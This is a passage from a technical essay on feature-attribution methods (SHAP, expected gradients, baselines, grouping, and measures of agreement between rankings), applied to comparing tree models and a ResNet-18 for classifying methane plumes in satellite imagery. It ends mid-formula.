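Without the absolute value, a feature that pushes half the patches strongly towards "plume" and half towards "artifact" could average zero. With it, the ranking no longer shows the direction of each effect. The ranking also mixes size with frequency, because an attribution of 0.02 on every patch gives the same average as 0.40 on one patch in twenty. Lundberg and colleagues therefore plot every case as a dot. In their model of mortality risk, some medical measurements had a low average but a very large effect on a few people.

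The units of the attributions can also differ between models. According to the documentation of the SHAP package, its TreeExplainer explains a model's raw output by default. This output is a probability for a standard random forest but the log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, for an XGBoost classifier. On the log-odds scale, a rise from 98% to 99% is a larger change than a rise from 50% to 60%. The choice of scale can therefore change the order of the features as well as the size of their attributions.

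### What the guarantees cover

TreeExplainer satisfies the conditions in the original argument for SHAP, including local accuracy (the sum matches the output, here 0.4 + 0.45 + 0.15 = 1) and consistency (a feature's credit never falls when its contribution rises). An older shortcut for trees, which credits features only in the order the tree tests them, violates consistency. TreeExplainer computes its values exactly, so repeated runs give the same answer.

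*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) showed that local accuracy, consistency and zero credit for missing inputs do not uniquely determine the Shapley value, although the original argument suggested they did. Revealing the features in one fixed order and crediting each with the resulting change in output also satisfies all three conditions. If a model multiplies three features that are each 1 in the case explained and almost always 0 elsewhere, this method gives nearly all the credit to the last feature revealed. Symmetry, the requirement that interchangeable features get equal credit, therefore has to be a separate condition.

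Nor do the conditions settle which $v$ to use. (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, object to the usual $v$ on formal grounds, with small trees in which the only feature that can change the prediction gets a score of zero.)

### Independent and conditional filling

Independent filling, also called interventional or marginal filling, replaces absent features with values from a background set. Conditional filling, also called observational filling, averages over cases that match on the features that are present.

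In a numerical example of a copied feature, the model is $f = x_1$, and $x_2$ is an exact copy of $x_1$ in the data. Their shared value is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the input to explain is $(x_1, x_2) = (1, 1)$.

| Known features | Independent filling | Conditional filling |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **Attributions to $x_1$ and $x_2$** | **0.5 and 0** | **0.25 and 0.25** |

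Independent and conditional filling differ only in the row where $x_2$ alone is known. Independent filling leaves $x_1$ equally likely to take either value, but conditional filling determines $x_1$ from $x_2$, so $x_2$ receives credit although the model never uses it.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) makes a causal argument for independent filling: to find a feature's effect on the output, one should set its value without changing the others, as in an experiment. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the choice depends on the purpose, with independent filling suited to describing the model and conditional filling to describing relationships in the data.

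When features are correlated, independent filling evaluates the model on feature combinations that were rare or absent in its training data, as *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) points out. With the methane features, it could even produce a maximum enhancement lower than the mean enhancement, which is impossible in a real patch. The model's output for such an input may be arbitrary.

Conditional filling avoids impossible patches but is hard to estimate. Sundararajan and Najmi consider a case whose value on every feature is unique in the dataset. Matching on any single feature leaves only the case itself, so whichever feature comes first gets all the credit, and after averaging over the orders every feature gets an equal share. Most of the methane features are continuous, so this would happen very often. Accepting near matches helps, but the attributions then depend on how close a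 match must be. In Sundararajan and Najmi's test on diabetes data, conditional filling gave credit to the seven of ten features that a linear model ignored.

For a comparison of what two models rely on, independent filling is still the better choice.

### What the software does by default

SHAP currently defaults to independent filling if the user supplies a background set, and otherwise to the branch-averaging method described above ("tree_path_dependent"). In the copy example, a tree for $f = x_1$ never tests $x_2$, so both methods attribute 0.5 to $x_1$ and 0 to $x_2$. Branch averaging therefore behaves like independent filling here, even though Lundberg and colleagues present it as an estimate of conditional expectations.

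When a tree tests two correlated features, branch averaging may not match either kind of filling. *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* (2022) attributes this to the branch weights, which assume that the features a tree splits on are independent of the others. In the plume example, 80% of the patches with good quality also have a high score, but when only quality is known, the tree still weights the two branches of its score test at 50% each.

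As a result, the attributions depend on the tree's layout. A tree that tests quality first and then the score gives the same output for every patch, but the attributions swap, to 0.15 for the score and 0.45 for quality. Independent and conditional filling would both give 0.3 to each feature, for either tree. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) constructs a similar pair of trees that a training algorithm would be almost equally likely to produce, and branch averaging ranks their features differently for at least 27% of the data. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) has a pair in which the same feature's attributions have opposite signs.

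Supplying a background set solves this problem. TreeExplainer then compares the patch with one reference case at a time, follows the tree paths that mixtures of their feature values can reach, and averages the results. Running time grows linearly with the number of reference cases. SHAP's documentation recommends 100 to 1,000, and Lundberg and colleagues used 200. Kurchaba and Schuit describe a background set for ResNet-18 but none for the tree models, so their tree rankings may come from branch averaging.

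### One physical quantity in several columns

The methane table has four features built on albedo: its mean inside each of the two plume outlines, and its correlation with methane over the whole patch and near the plume. It has the same four for aerosol. If albedo's total importance is 0.20 and the four features share it equally, each has 0.05 and ranks below a lone feature with 0.08. A single albedo feature carrying the same information would have ranked first.

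The learning algorithm also affects the split. In the copy example, a random forest that considers one randomly chosen feature per tree would use $x_1$ in about half its trees and $x_2$ in the rest. The forest computes roughly $(x_1 + x_2)/2$, so even independent filling gives each feature 0.25, and here the equal split reflects the model itself. A boosted model that always considers both features and breaks ties in favour of the first would give $x_1$ all the attribution. Kurchaba and Schuit note that random forests tend to choose among correlated features almost interchangeably, and mention this as a possible reason for the differences between their two tree rankings.

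Rankings should therefore also be given by family of features. The simplest method is to add up the family's attributions for each patch, then average the absolute values of these totals across patches. Adding up the published mean absolute values instead can give a larger total, because contributions within a family can cancel. If two albedo features contribute +0.10 and −0.08 to a prediction, together they move it by 0.02, but their absolute values add up to 0.18.

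A more principled method treats each family as one player in the Shapley calculation, so all its features become known at once. The Owen value, discussed in *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*, also divides each family's credit among its members. Grouping also makes the choice of filling less important. In the copy example, $x_1$ and $x_2$ together get 0.5 with either filling.

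Someone still has to decide which family each feature belongs to. The correlation between methane and albedo could belong to either family, so a ranking by family should state which one includes it. A top-ten list of features is not enough to reconstruct such a ranking, because features outside the top ten may also add to a family's total attribution.

### Changing how a feature is encoded

The way a quantity is encoded can change its importance rank, even when it takes up only one column. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) tested this on US census data in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*. They grouped ages into buckets, then trained XGBoost to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. With 5 or 10 buckets, the rank of age moved by as many as 20 places for some people. Where age had been the most important feature, it often fell three to five places.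 With more buckets, age became more important again.

That experiment used a newly trained model for each encoding, so part of the change may be real. A model that receives only a coarse age has less information about age to rely on.

A second experiment kept the model fixed and changed only the data given to the explainer. For one person, replacing each age with the median of one of 12 equal intervals moved age from first place to fifth. The experiment also included a search for interval boundaries that would make age look as unimportant as possible. The altered attributions still added up to the model's original decision for at least 88% of people. In a task on public health insurance, merging the categories "White" and "Black" reduced the attribution to race almost to zero, and the attributions still added up to the original decision for 98% of people.

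TreeExplainer's guarantees still hold here. The second explanation is also exact, but it describes a different function, the bucketing followed by the model. An auditor who receives only the processed data cannot tell the difference, so Hwang and colleagues want audits to cover data processing too.

Replacing a positive feature with its logarithm barely affects a decision tree or its attributions, because the tree uses only the order of the feature's values. Encodings that discard or merge information are more likely to change the attributions, and engineered image features do this by design. The methane outlines, for instance, depend on two thresholds that Schuit and colleagues chose. Retraining with a few other thresholds would show how much the choice affects the ranking.

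### Support vector machines

A support vector machine has no branches to average over, so TreeExplainer does not apply. Sampling can estimate Shapley values for any model. One method draws a random order of the features and a random background case, switches the features one by one from the background case's values to the patch's, and records how much the output changes at each step. Each feature's average change over many such draws estimates its Shapley value under independent filling. KernelSHAP, the best-known sampling method, instead evaluates a sample of feature subsets and fits a weighted regression to the outputs.

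With 41 features, each order takes 42 runs of the model. A thousand orders for each of the 562 test patches in the methane study would take about 24 million runs. If a feature's contribution has a standard deviation of 0.1 across orders, the standard error for one patch is about 0.003, and halving it takes four times as many orders. Noise also inflates the mean absolute attribution of weak features, because positive and negative errors don't cancel once absolute values are taken. Lundberg and colleagues estimated that sampling would take almost two days of processor time to explain their kidney disease dataset (333 features and 10,745 visits) with little noise.

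*Amortized Linear-time Exact Shapley Value for Product-Kernel Methods* (Mohammadi, Chau and Muandet, 2025) presents an exact method for some support vector machines. A kernel measures the similarity between the case and a training example, and common kernels, including the radial basis function, are products with one factor per feature. The method removes a feature by setting its factor to 1, and the computing time then grows only with the square of the number of features. But a factor of 1 means that the case matches every training example exactly on that feature. This is neither independent nor conditional filling, so the results are not directly comparable with TreeExplainer's.

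Permutation importance needs less computation. It shuffles one feature's values among the test patches and measures how much the model's accuracy, or another score, drops. Ten shuffles of each methane feature would take about 230,000 runs, a hundredth of the number needed for the sampling above. Schuit and colleagues used a method of this kind for their 2023 classifier. It gives only a global ranking and doesn't explain single patches. Because it measures effects on performance rather than on outputs, a feature that changes many outputs without making them more accurate can have large Shapley values and a permutation importance near zero. According to Lundberg and colleagues, permutation importance can also miss effects that depend on several features together.

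Correlated features are a problem because shuffling one leaves the other intact. Suppose a model computes $(x_1 + x_2)/2$, where the two features are identical and both equal the label. Its ROC-AUC is 1. Shuffling either feature alone lowers it to 0.875, while shuffling both together, so that they still match, lowers it to 0.5. The separate drops add up to only half of the joint drop, whereas Shapley values would divide the full drop between the features. The remedy, as for Shapley values, is to group the features, here by shuffling a whole family together and reporting the drop for the family.

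## Computing attributions for a residual network on image patches

TreeExplainer follows the branches of decision trees, so it can't be applied to a residual network. For ResNet-18, Kurchaba and Schuit used expected gradients, a method based on the network's gradients, which are the rates at which the output changes as each input changes. A methane patch of 32 by 32 pixels with 15 channels has 15,360 inputs, and a single backward pass through the network computes the gradients for all of them.

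### From a gradient to expected gradients

The gradient at the patch itself can be misleading. Once the evidence for a plume is strong, the output levels off, so small changes to the methane pixels barely affect it even if the network depends on them heavily. This is called saturation. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) demonstrates it by fading photographs in from a blank image. The score for the correct class rises early and then hardly changes.

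Integrated gradients avoids the problem by adding up gradients over the whole fade. It moves in a straight line from a reference image $x'$, also called the baseline, to the image $x$. By the chain rule, the change in output along the line splits into one term per input:

$$f(x) - f(x') = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is the fraction of the way travelled. The term for input $i$ is its attribution.

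The result depends on the reference, and there is rarely a good reason to prefer one image over all others. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, therefore average over a background set $D$. Averaging over references and integrating over $\alpha$ are both expectations, so they combine into one:

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\ \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\right].$$

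To estimate the attributions, the software draws a random reference from the background and a random $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, blends the patch and the reference in that proportion, and computes the gradient at the blend. It multiplies each input's gradient by the difference between the patch and the reference at that input, then repeats the procedure and averages the results. The attributions sum to the output for the patch minus the average output over the background. If a network outputs 0.9 for a patch and averages 0.6 over the background, the attributions sum to 0.3.

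This sum also helps check whether there are enough draws. A large gap between the two sides means more are needed. A small gap is weaker evidence that there are enough, because errors in different pixels can cancel. SHAP makes 200 draws by default. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* used 500 and found that expected gradients still converged more slowly than integrated gradients with a single reference.

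Erion and colleagues compared the two methods on 18 benchmarks with synthetic tabular data. Expected gradients scored higher on 17, usually by only 2 or 3%.

### Not the same quantity as the Shapley value

Integrated gradients and Shapley values give different attributions for $f = x_1^2 x_2$ at (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0). On the straight line from the baseline to (1, 1), both inputs equal $\alpha$. The gradient for $x_1$ is $2x_1x_2 = 2\alpha^2$, which integrates to 2/3, and the gradient for $x_2$ is $x_1^2 = \alpha^2$, which integrates to 1/3. With Shapley values, whichever input is added second contributes the full 1, because the function is 0 unless both are present. Averaging over the two orders gives each input 1/2.

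The difference can change which input ranks first. Adding $0.2x_2$ to the function raises the attribution of $x_2$ by 0.2 under both definitions. Integrated gradients still ranks $x_1$ first, by 0.67 to 0.53, but the Shapley values rank $x_2$ first, by 0.7 to 0.5.

Sundararajan and Najmi explain the disagreement geometrically. Shapley values are computed by switching inputs one at a time from the reference value to the actual value, which traces the edges of a cube, while integrated gradients follows the cube's diagonal. One of their examples is the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with inputs (5, 1) and reference values (0, 0). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the second input because that input determines the output all along the diagonal. The Shapley values are 0.5 each, although the paper prints 2.5 and −1.5, which do not follow from its own definition. The two methods agree if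 the function is linear in each input while the others stay fixed, which is true of $x_1x_2$ but not of a residual network.

Averaging integrated gradients over many references doesn't turn them into Shapley values. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2019) proved that averaging single-reference Shapley values over a background set gives the Shapley values for that background. Averaging integrated gradients gives the average of a different quantity, the Aumann–Shapley value. SHAP's documentation calls integrated gradients "a bit different from SHAP values" and presents expected gradients as an adaptation that approximates SHAP values. Captum, another explanation library, has a version of this approximation that assumes the inputs are independent and the explanation is a sum of separate effects. Satellite images don't meet the first assumption, because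 their neighbouring pixels are far from independent.

The methane study therefore uses the name SHAP for both Shapley values of the trees and expected gradients of ResNet-18. Nobody has measured how much expected gradients differ from Shapley values for that network, but *Monte Carlo Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley (MMBS)* (Schut, van Liere and van Leeuwen, 2026) describes a practical way to do so. The method puts the inputs in random order and moves them from reference to actual values in groups, applying integrated gradients within each group. The average over orders is the Shapley value for that baseline when each group contains one input, and integrated gradients when a single group contains them all. On pictures of clothing and on photographs, even large groups gave maps very similar to sampled Shapley values, and the calculation was orders of magnitude faster. For a methane patch, moving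 inputs one at a time takes 15,360 steps per order, while moving them in groups of 512 takes 30.

### Choosing the background

Every attribution compares the input with a baseline. *Carefully choose the baseline* (2022), a study of networks in geoscience, argues that the attribution task is ill-defined without a stated baseline, even for a very simple model. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) adds that methods without an explicit baseline still have an implicit one. For example, multiplying the gradient by the input compares the input with zero, which is the average after standardisation. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output back through the network by fixed rules, and the choice of rule sets the baseline.

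A pixel equal to its reference gets an attribution of exactly zero, because the factor $x_i - x'_i$ is zero. With a black baseline, the black parts of a killer whale therefore receive no attribution, however much the network relies on them. Chen and colleagues found the same bias on small colour photographs, where a zero baseline gave dark regions low attributions. Using 1,000 random reference images corrected this.

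The plume mask in the methane patches has a similar problem because it is zero outside the outline. Where a pixel is outside the outline in both the patch and a reference, the mask receives no attribution from that comparison, even if the absence of a plume there affects the network's output. Where a pixel is inside the outline only in the reference, the mask can receive attribution for the absence. With 50 references, the mask's attribution map may therefore contain faint traces of 50 other outlines.

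Each artificial baseline can give too little credit to different pixels. A blurred copy of the image gives little credit to pixels that resemble their neighbours, which would put a broad, smooth plume at a disadvantage. Random noise can match a pixel by chance. The choice of baseline measurably affects attributions for networks of the kind in the methane study. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) tested integrated gradients on 500 photographs with a ResNet-18 and scored how well the attributions ranked the pixels. The scores were 0.156 with a zero baseline, 0.272 with the average colour and 0.304 with a blurred image.

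Such scores can't settle which baseline is best, because the tests also have to replace pixels with something. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) scored more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet-50 by deleting the pixels each method ranked highest. The order of the methods depended strongly on what replaced the deleted pixels. They proved that this happens even for a linear model. Integrated gradients is among the optimal methods if the replacement is zero, but the plain gradient is optimal if the test adds uniform noise. None of the standard replacements they tried both removed the information and kept the image close to the training images.

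Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, argue that the baseline should lie on the decision boundary, where the network favours neither class, and they give a search procedure that finds one for each input. Their experiments use only synthetic data. Many images lie on a boundary, and they can produce very different attributions, so the procedure needs a second criterion to choose among them.

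When real images are used as references, the attributions depend on which class those images come from. Suppose a network outputs 0.9 for every plume and 0.1 for every artifact. If Kurchaba and Schuit drew their 50 references from the training set, about 34 were plumes, which would make the average background output 0.64. The pixel attributions would then sum to 0.26 for a plume patch and −0.54 for an artifact. With only artifacts as references, they would sum to 0.80 for a plume and 0 for an artifact. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025), which explains tumour detection in tissue slides, takes references from the opposite class because same-class references make the maps less discriminating. For plumes, artifact references are suited to explaining why the network classified a patch as a plume rather than an artifact, and a mixed background is suited to explaining why its output differs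 from the average.

The background can also change which properties look important. When Chen and colleagues explained the predicted mortality of a 67-year-old man, his age and sex dominated in comparison with the general population but no longer mattered in comparison with other men over 60. A desert patch is brighter than most patches from around the world, so with a global background, albedo can similarly receive attribution for overall brightness. With references over similar ground, the attribution would mainly reflect the pattern within the patch, which is what Kurchaba and Schuit's interpretation is about. The engineered correlation between methane and albedo does not depend on overall brightness.

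If one pixel's attribution varies between references with standard deviation $s$, the standard error of its average is about $0.14s$ with 50 references and $0.03s$ with 1,000. More draws from the same 50 images do not reduce this error. Kurchaba and Schuit describe their choice of the number of references as a compromise between stability and computing time. Repeating the calculation with a second set of 50 references would show whether the channel ranking is stable.

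Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients*, object that expected gradients treats all references as equally informative. They give a reference more weight if masking only a few of the pixels ranked highest using it sharply lowers the output. For a ResNet-50, the weights improved the score on a deletion test from 0.044 to 0.029 (lower is better). But the weights are based on nearly the same property that the test measures, and most of the references were plain colours, so the benefit for a background of real patches is uncertain.

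### Paths through impossible inputs

A blend of two methane patches is an unusual input, and Sarpong and Commey point out that training does not constrain a network's gradients outside the range of its data. The problem is worst for channels whose intermediate values have no meaning.

Interpolating between the reference and the patch can produce unrealistic values in the plume mask, the channel that ranked first. The first network passes on only patches that score above 0.5, so a mask should contain zeros and a single value above 0.5, in one connected outline. If the patch has an outline with the value 0.9 and the reference has one elsewhere with the value 0.8, the mask halfway along the line contains two outlines, with values of 0.45 and 0.40. ResNet-18 was not trained on masks with two outlines or values that low, but its gradients there count as much as those anywhere else on the line.

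The surface-type channel holds a code for each pixel. If the codes were 0 for land, 1 for water and 2 for coast, the straight path from land to coast would pass through water. Renumbering the types would change the path, and possibly the attribution, even though the surface itself stayed the same.

Shapley values avoid these intermediate values because each input switches directly between its value in the reference and its value in the patch. But computing them also involves impossible inputs, in which some pixels come from the patch and others from the reference.

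Hama, Mase and Owen (2022), in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, consider three ways to handle binary inputs in integrated gradients. The simplest lets them take values between 0 and 1. Another interpolates between the outputs at the permitted values, which takes exponentially many evaluations. The last uses a path that jumps from 0 to 1. They prefer the simplest for its speed, and on house prices, where all but two inputs were binary, it ranked the inputs nearly as well as KernelSHAP. That result may not carry over to a mask of 1,024 pixels whose shape matters. For methane, a jump seems better. The whole mask could switch at one point on the path, with the resulting change in output credited to the channel, but this would lose the map of attributions within the mask.

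### Grad-CAM, occlusion and LIME

Grad-CAM answers a narrower question, roughly where in the image the support for a class lies. It uses the feature maps $A_k$ from the last convolutional layer. In the notation of Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, it computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_k \omega_k A_k\Bigr),$$

where $\omega_k$ is the gradient of the class score with respect to $A_k$, averaged over all positions, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Evidence against the class therefore disappears from the map.

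A Grad-CAM map has the same resolution as the last convolutional layer. A standard ResNet-18 shrinks each side of its input by a factor of 32, which leaves 7 by 7 values for a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels and a single value for a methane patch. A finer map would need an earlier layer or a network that shrinks the patch less. Neither change would show which channel made a region important, such as methane or albedo, because the first layer already mixes all 15.

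Occlusion tests the model directly by replacing a region or channel of the input and recording the change in output. Replacing each of the 15 channels with the same channel from 50 other patches takes 750 runs per patch and keeps every mask and surface code valid. The result is easy to state as, for example, the drop in output when the albedo comes from another patch. But the changes from separate replacements need not add up to a meaningful total. As with permutation importance, channels that carry much the same information, such as altitude and surface pressure, have to be replaced together.

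LIME estimates the effects of many regions at once by dividing the image into segments, hiding random combinations of them, and fitting a linear model to the resulting outputs. Each segment's coefficient is its importance. The result depends on the segmentation, because all pixels in a segment share one coefficient. Segments in photographs usually follow colour and edges, but for a methane patch the analyst has to choose which channel to segment. Segmenting the methane channel would separate the plume from its surroundings, while segmenting the albedo channel might put half the plume in the same segment as a dry lake bed. Hiding a segment in every channel also doesn't show which channel mattered. To distinguish them, the analyst can treat each combination of segment and channel as a separate input.

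### Reading an attribution map

A positive attribution in an expected-gradients map means that moving the pixel from its reference values to its actual value raised the output, on average. A low pixel value can therefore have a positive attribution. If an albedo pixel is 0.2 darker than its reference and the average gradient is −0.5, its attribution is +0.1, and its darkness counts towards a plume. To tell whether a high or low value favours a plume, readers need the pixel's value and the reference values as well as the map. Many studies plot only absolute attributions, which removes the sign.

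If software stretches each map to the full colour range, a patch with negligible attributions looks as dramatic as one with large attributions, so two maps can be compared by eye only if they share a colour scale. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* caps values at the 99th percentile so that a few extreme pixels do not dominate, but this also hides how extreme those pixels are. Integrated gradients often gives strongly positive and strongly negative values to neighbouring pixels in a nearly uniform area, as Schut and colleagues note, so single pixels deserve little weight and sums over a region are more stable.

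Against a background made up mostly of plumes, the attributions for a confidently rejected artifact should have a clearly negative total. In the artifact that Kurchaba and Schuit mapped, positive and negative attributions roughly balance in the channels shown, so either the network was unsure about this patch or most of the evidence against a plume was in other channels.

An attribution map can look sensible without being accurate. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* describes a network trained on images of handwritten digits in which the top left corner encoded the label. An edge detector, which does not use the network, produced a map that traced the digits neatly. Expected gradients highlighted the corner, and removing the corner confirmed that the network relied on it.

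Even an accurate map shows only where the output is sensitive, not what the network computes there. High attributions for methane and albedo therefore cannot confirm Kurchaba and Schuit's suggestion that ResNet-18 may compare the two patterns. A more direct test would rotate the albedo and the other ground channels by 180 degrees and leave the methane and the mask in place. Every ground value would still be present, but under a different part of the plume. If the network compares the patterns, its output should change most for artifacts whose methane pattern follows the ground.

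## Putting the two sets of attributions on a common scale

Kurchaba and Schuit based their suggestion about albedo on a ranking of 41 features and a ranking of 15 channels of 1,024 pixels each. Albedo is one entry in the network's list but four in the trees', so it could rank high among channels and low among features even if both models relied on it equally. TreeExplainer also gives each feature one attribution per patch, while expected gradients gives each channel 1,024. The analyst has to combine those 1,024 numbers before ranking the channels, and the method of combining them can determine the ranking.

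### From pixels to one number per channel

Suppose two channels have only four pixels each:

| Channel | Pixel attributions | Net total | Mean absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.30, −0.28, +0.25, −0.23 | 0.04 | 0.265 |
| B | +0.05, +0.05, +0.05, +0.05 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

Channel A is about five times as important as channel B by mean absolute value, but B is five times as important as A by net total. The rankings differ because positive and negative pixel attributions cancel in the net total, which measures how far the channel as a whole moved the output. The mean absolute value measures the average size of the pixel attributions, regardless of sign.

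Kurchaba and Schuit rank channels by mean absolute attribution and also plot the mean positive and mean negative attributions within each channel. They therefore seem to have taken absolute values pixel by pixel, which favours channels like A. For the trees, each feature has only one signed attribution per patch, so positive and negative values can't cancel within it.

This may also partly explain why, in the study, ResNet-18's channels push predictions in both directions while most tree features push them in one. Each channel has 1,024 attributions per patch, so it has many chances to include both signs. A fairer comparison would use each feature's attribution and each channel's net total in each patch.

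Taking absolute values before summing also lets noise build up. Suppose every pixel attribution in a channel should be zero, but the estimates have independent errors with standard deviation $s$. The absolute values of the 1,024 estimates add up to about $820s$, whereas the signed sum is typically only about $26s$ in size because most of the errors cancel.

### A whole channel as one player

Another option is to skip pixel attributions and treat each channel, like each family of engineered features, as one player in the Shapley calculation. Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021) define this in *groupShapley* for any division of the inputs into groups, using the ordinary Shapley formula with whole groups in place of single inputs.

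Jullum and colleagues proved that a group's Shapley value equals the sum of its members' Shapley values if the groups are independent and the model adds up a separate function of each group. Otherwise the two can differ. For example, if a model multiplies three inputs, all 1 in the case explained and 0 in the reference, each input has a Shapley value of 1/3. If the first two form a group, their individual values sum to 2/3, but the group gets 1/2 when treated as one player, the same as the remaining input. Here, summing individual values gives the larger group extra credit for having more members, which matters when one physical quantity has four columns in a table and another has one.

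In their simulations with ten features, the two totals drifted apart as the correlation between groups rose. (They also report a large gap for independent features when pairs of features from different groups interact non-linearly. The definitions can't produce that gap, because both methods split a two-feature interaction in half, so it probably comes from the computation.)

The effect can be large for a network whose channels carry balanced credit. If replacing a whole channel barely changes the output, the channel gets a small value, however large its pixel attributions are. Channel A could fall from first place to last. A channel that raises the output for half the patches and lowers it for the other half would keep its importance, because the absolute value is taken of each patch's total. The published averages for ResNet-18 do not show whether credit balances within each patch or across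 patches.

A network can depend on an input even when that input's average attribution is small. If the network's output depends on whether methane follows albedo, replacing the albedo changes the output mainly for patches where the two match. Those patches may be a minority, so attributions should be averaged separately for plumes and artifacts.

Lee and Li (2026), in *Evaluating the Alignment Between GeoAI Explanations and Domain Knowledge*, applied group values to networks that map floods from satellite images. They sorted six image bands into three groups (radar, visible light and near-infrared), which leaves only eight combinations to evaluate, and trained five network architectures ten times each. The architectures were about equally accurate under cloud, with an average overlap between predicted and actual water of 84% to 86%. But radar ranked first for 55% to 91% of correctly detected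 water pixels, depending on the architecture. Because the three groups were the same for every architecture, these percentages can be compared directly, unlike pixel maps.

Lee and Li replaced each absent group with its average, a shortcut they justify by assuming that the groups are independent and the network is roughly linear. This would work poorly for the methane patches, because averaging the plume masks produces a blur unlike any real mask. Substituting whole channels from other patches would work better. With 50 reference patches, an exact calculation takes about 1.6 million runs per patch for 15 channels and 3,200 for six groups.

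### Output units and normalisation

Attributions are in the units of the output they explain. The tree explanations may already differ in units, since SHAP by default explains probability for a random forest and log-odds for XGBoost. Expected gradients can explain a network's probability or log-odds, whichever the analyst selects.

*Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) analyzes a model whose log-odds are a weighted sum of the features. A feature's Shapley value depends only on that feature on the log-odds scale, but also depends on the values of the other features on the probability scale. This is because the same change in log-odds changes the probability less when the probability is already close to 0 or 1.

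Choosing between log-odds and probability can reverse a ranking of features. Suppose feature A raises one patch from log-odds 0 to 4 and does nothing to two others, while feature B raises only the other two, each from 0 to 1.5. The average effect over the three patches is 1.33 for A and 1.00 for B in log-odds, but 0.16 for A and 0.21 for B in probability. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) shows a reversal like this in a real tree model.

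Probability is a more practical scale than log-odds for the methane comparison. A random forest can output a probability of exactly 0 or 1, which makes the log-odds infinite, and XGBoost and ResNet-18 can also output probabilities.

Even with the same units, a model with more extreme outputs has larger attributions for every group. Dividing each group's importance by the total over all groups removes this difference, but the resulting shares depend on one another. If the importances are 0.10 for the plume, 0.10 for albedo and 0.10 for everything else, albedo has a share of 33%. If the plume's importance rises to 0.30, albedo's share falls to 20% even though its own importance is still 0.10. Dividing by the standard deviation of the model's output avoids this. It's best to report the unscaled values as well.

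### Measuring agreement

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who use explanation methods. All but one said that raw values from different methods are not directly comparable. The interviewees instead looked at the top features, their order and their signs. The same caution applies here, because expected gradients and Shapley values are different quantities.

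Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into six measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top $k$ features that two explanations have in common. Rank agreement counts only the common features in the same position, sign agreement counts only those with the same sign, and signed rank agreement requires both. As *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) notes, these four depend on the top $k$ alone, while the other two, rank correlation and pairwise rank agreement, use every feature the analyst includes. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order.

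The top-ten lists of the two methane tree models share eight features, which gives a feature agreement of 0.8. Only three features hold the same position in both lists, so the rank agreement is 0.3. The rank correlation is 0.81, but it covers only the eight shared features and leaves out those on which the lists disagree most.

Chance agreement also depends on the length of the lists. Two random top-ten lists from 41 features share 24% of their entries on average, while two random top-three lists from six groups share 50%. With six groups, about one random ordering in twenty has a rank correlation of 0.77 or more with a given ordering. Grouping features makes two explanations comparable, but having fewer items makes it harder to distinguish real agreement from chance.

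*Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (2022) argues that rank correlation is too sensitive to tiny differences in importance, and recommends Pearson correlation instead. For example, if four features have importances of 0.30, 0.051, 0.050 and 0.049 in one model and 0.30, 0.049, 0.050 and 0.051 in another, the two sets of importances are practically identical. Their rank correlation is only 0.2, while their Pearson correlation is almost 1.

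Pearson correlation has the opposite weakness, because one dominant input can hide disagreement about the rest. If the importances are 0.30, 0.06, 0.04 and 0.02 in one model and 0.30, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06 in the other, the correlation is 0.97, even though two of the inputs differ threefold. This could happen with the methane models, because the first network's plume score is the most important input in all of them. The correlation should be computed both with and without the plume score and shown next to a plot of the importances.

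Lee and Li compare a ranking with an unordered set of groups that experts consider relevant. Their score, mean average precision, is highest when the relevant groups rank highest. All five architectures scored above 95% when the expected set was radar and near-infrared. However, a random order of three groups scores 58% on average when two are relevant, compared with 33% when only one is.

### Carrying credit through a chain of models

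Grouping makes explanations comparable at the level of physical quantities. To compare them in more detail, the analyst has to translate one model's inputs into the other's, for example by mapping a feature-based model's attributions back to the pixels.

Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2022), in *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values*, do this for chains of models, such as a network that computes features for a tree model. Their method, G-DeepSHAP, first credits the tree model's output to the features, then divides each feature's credit among the pixels behind it. For pixel $i$ and one reference image $x'$,

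$$\phi_i = \sum_j c_{ij}\,\frac{\psi_j}{h_j(x)-h_j(x')},$$

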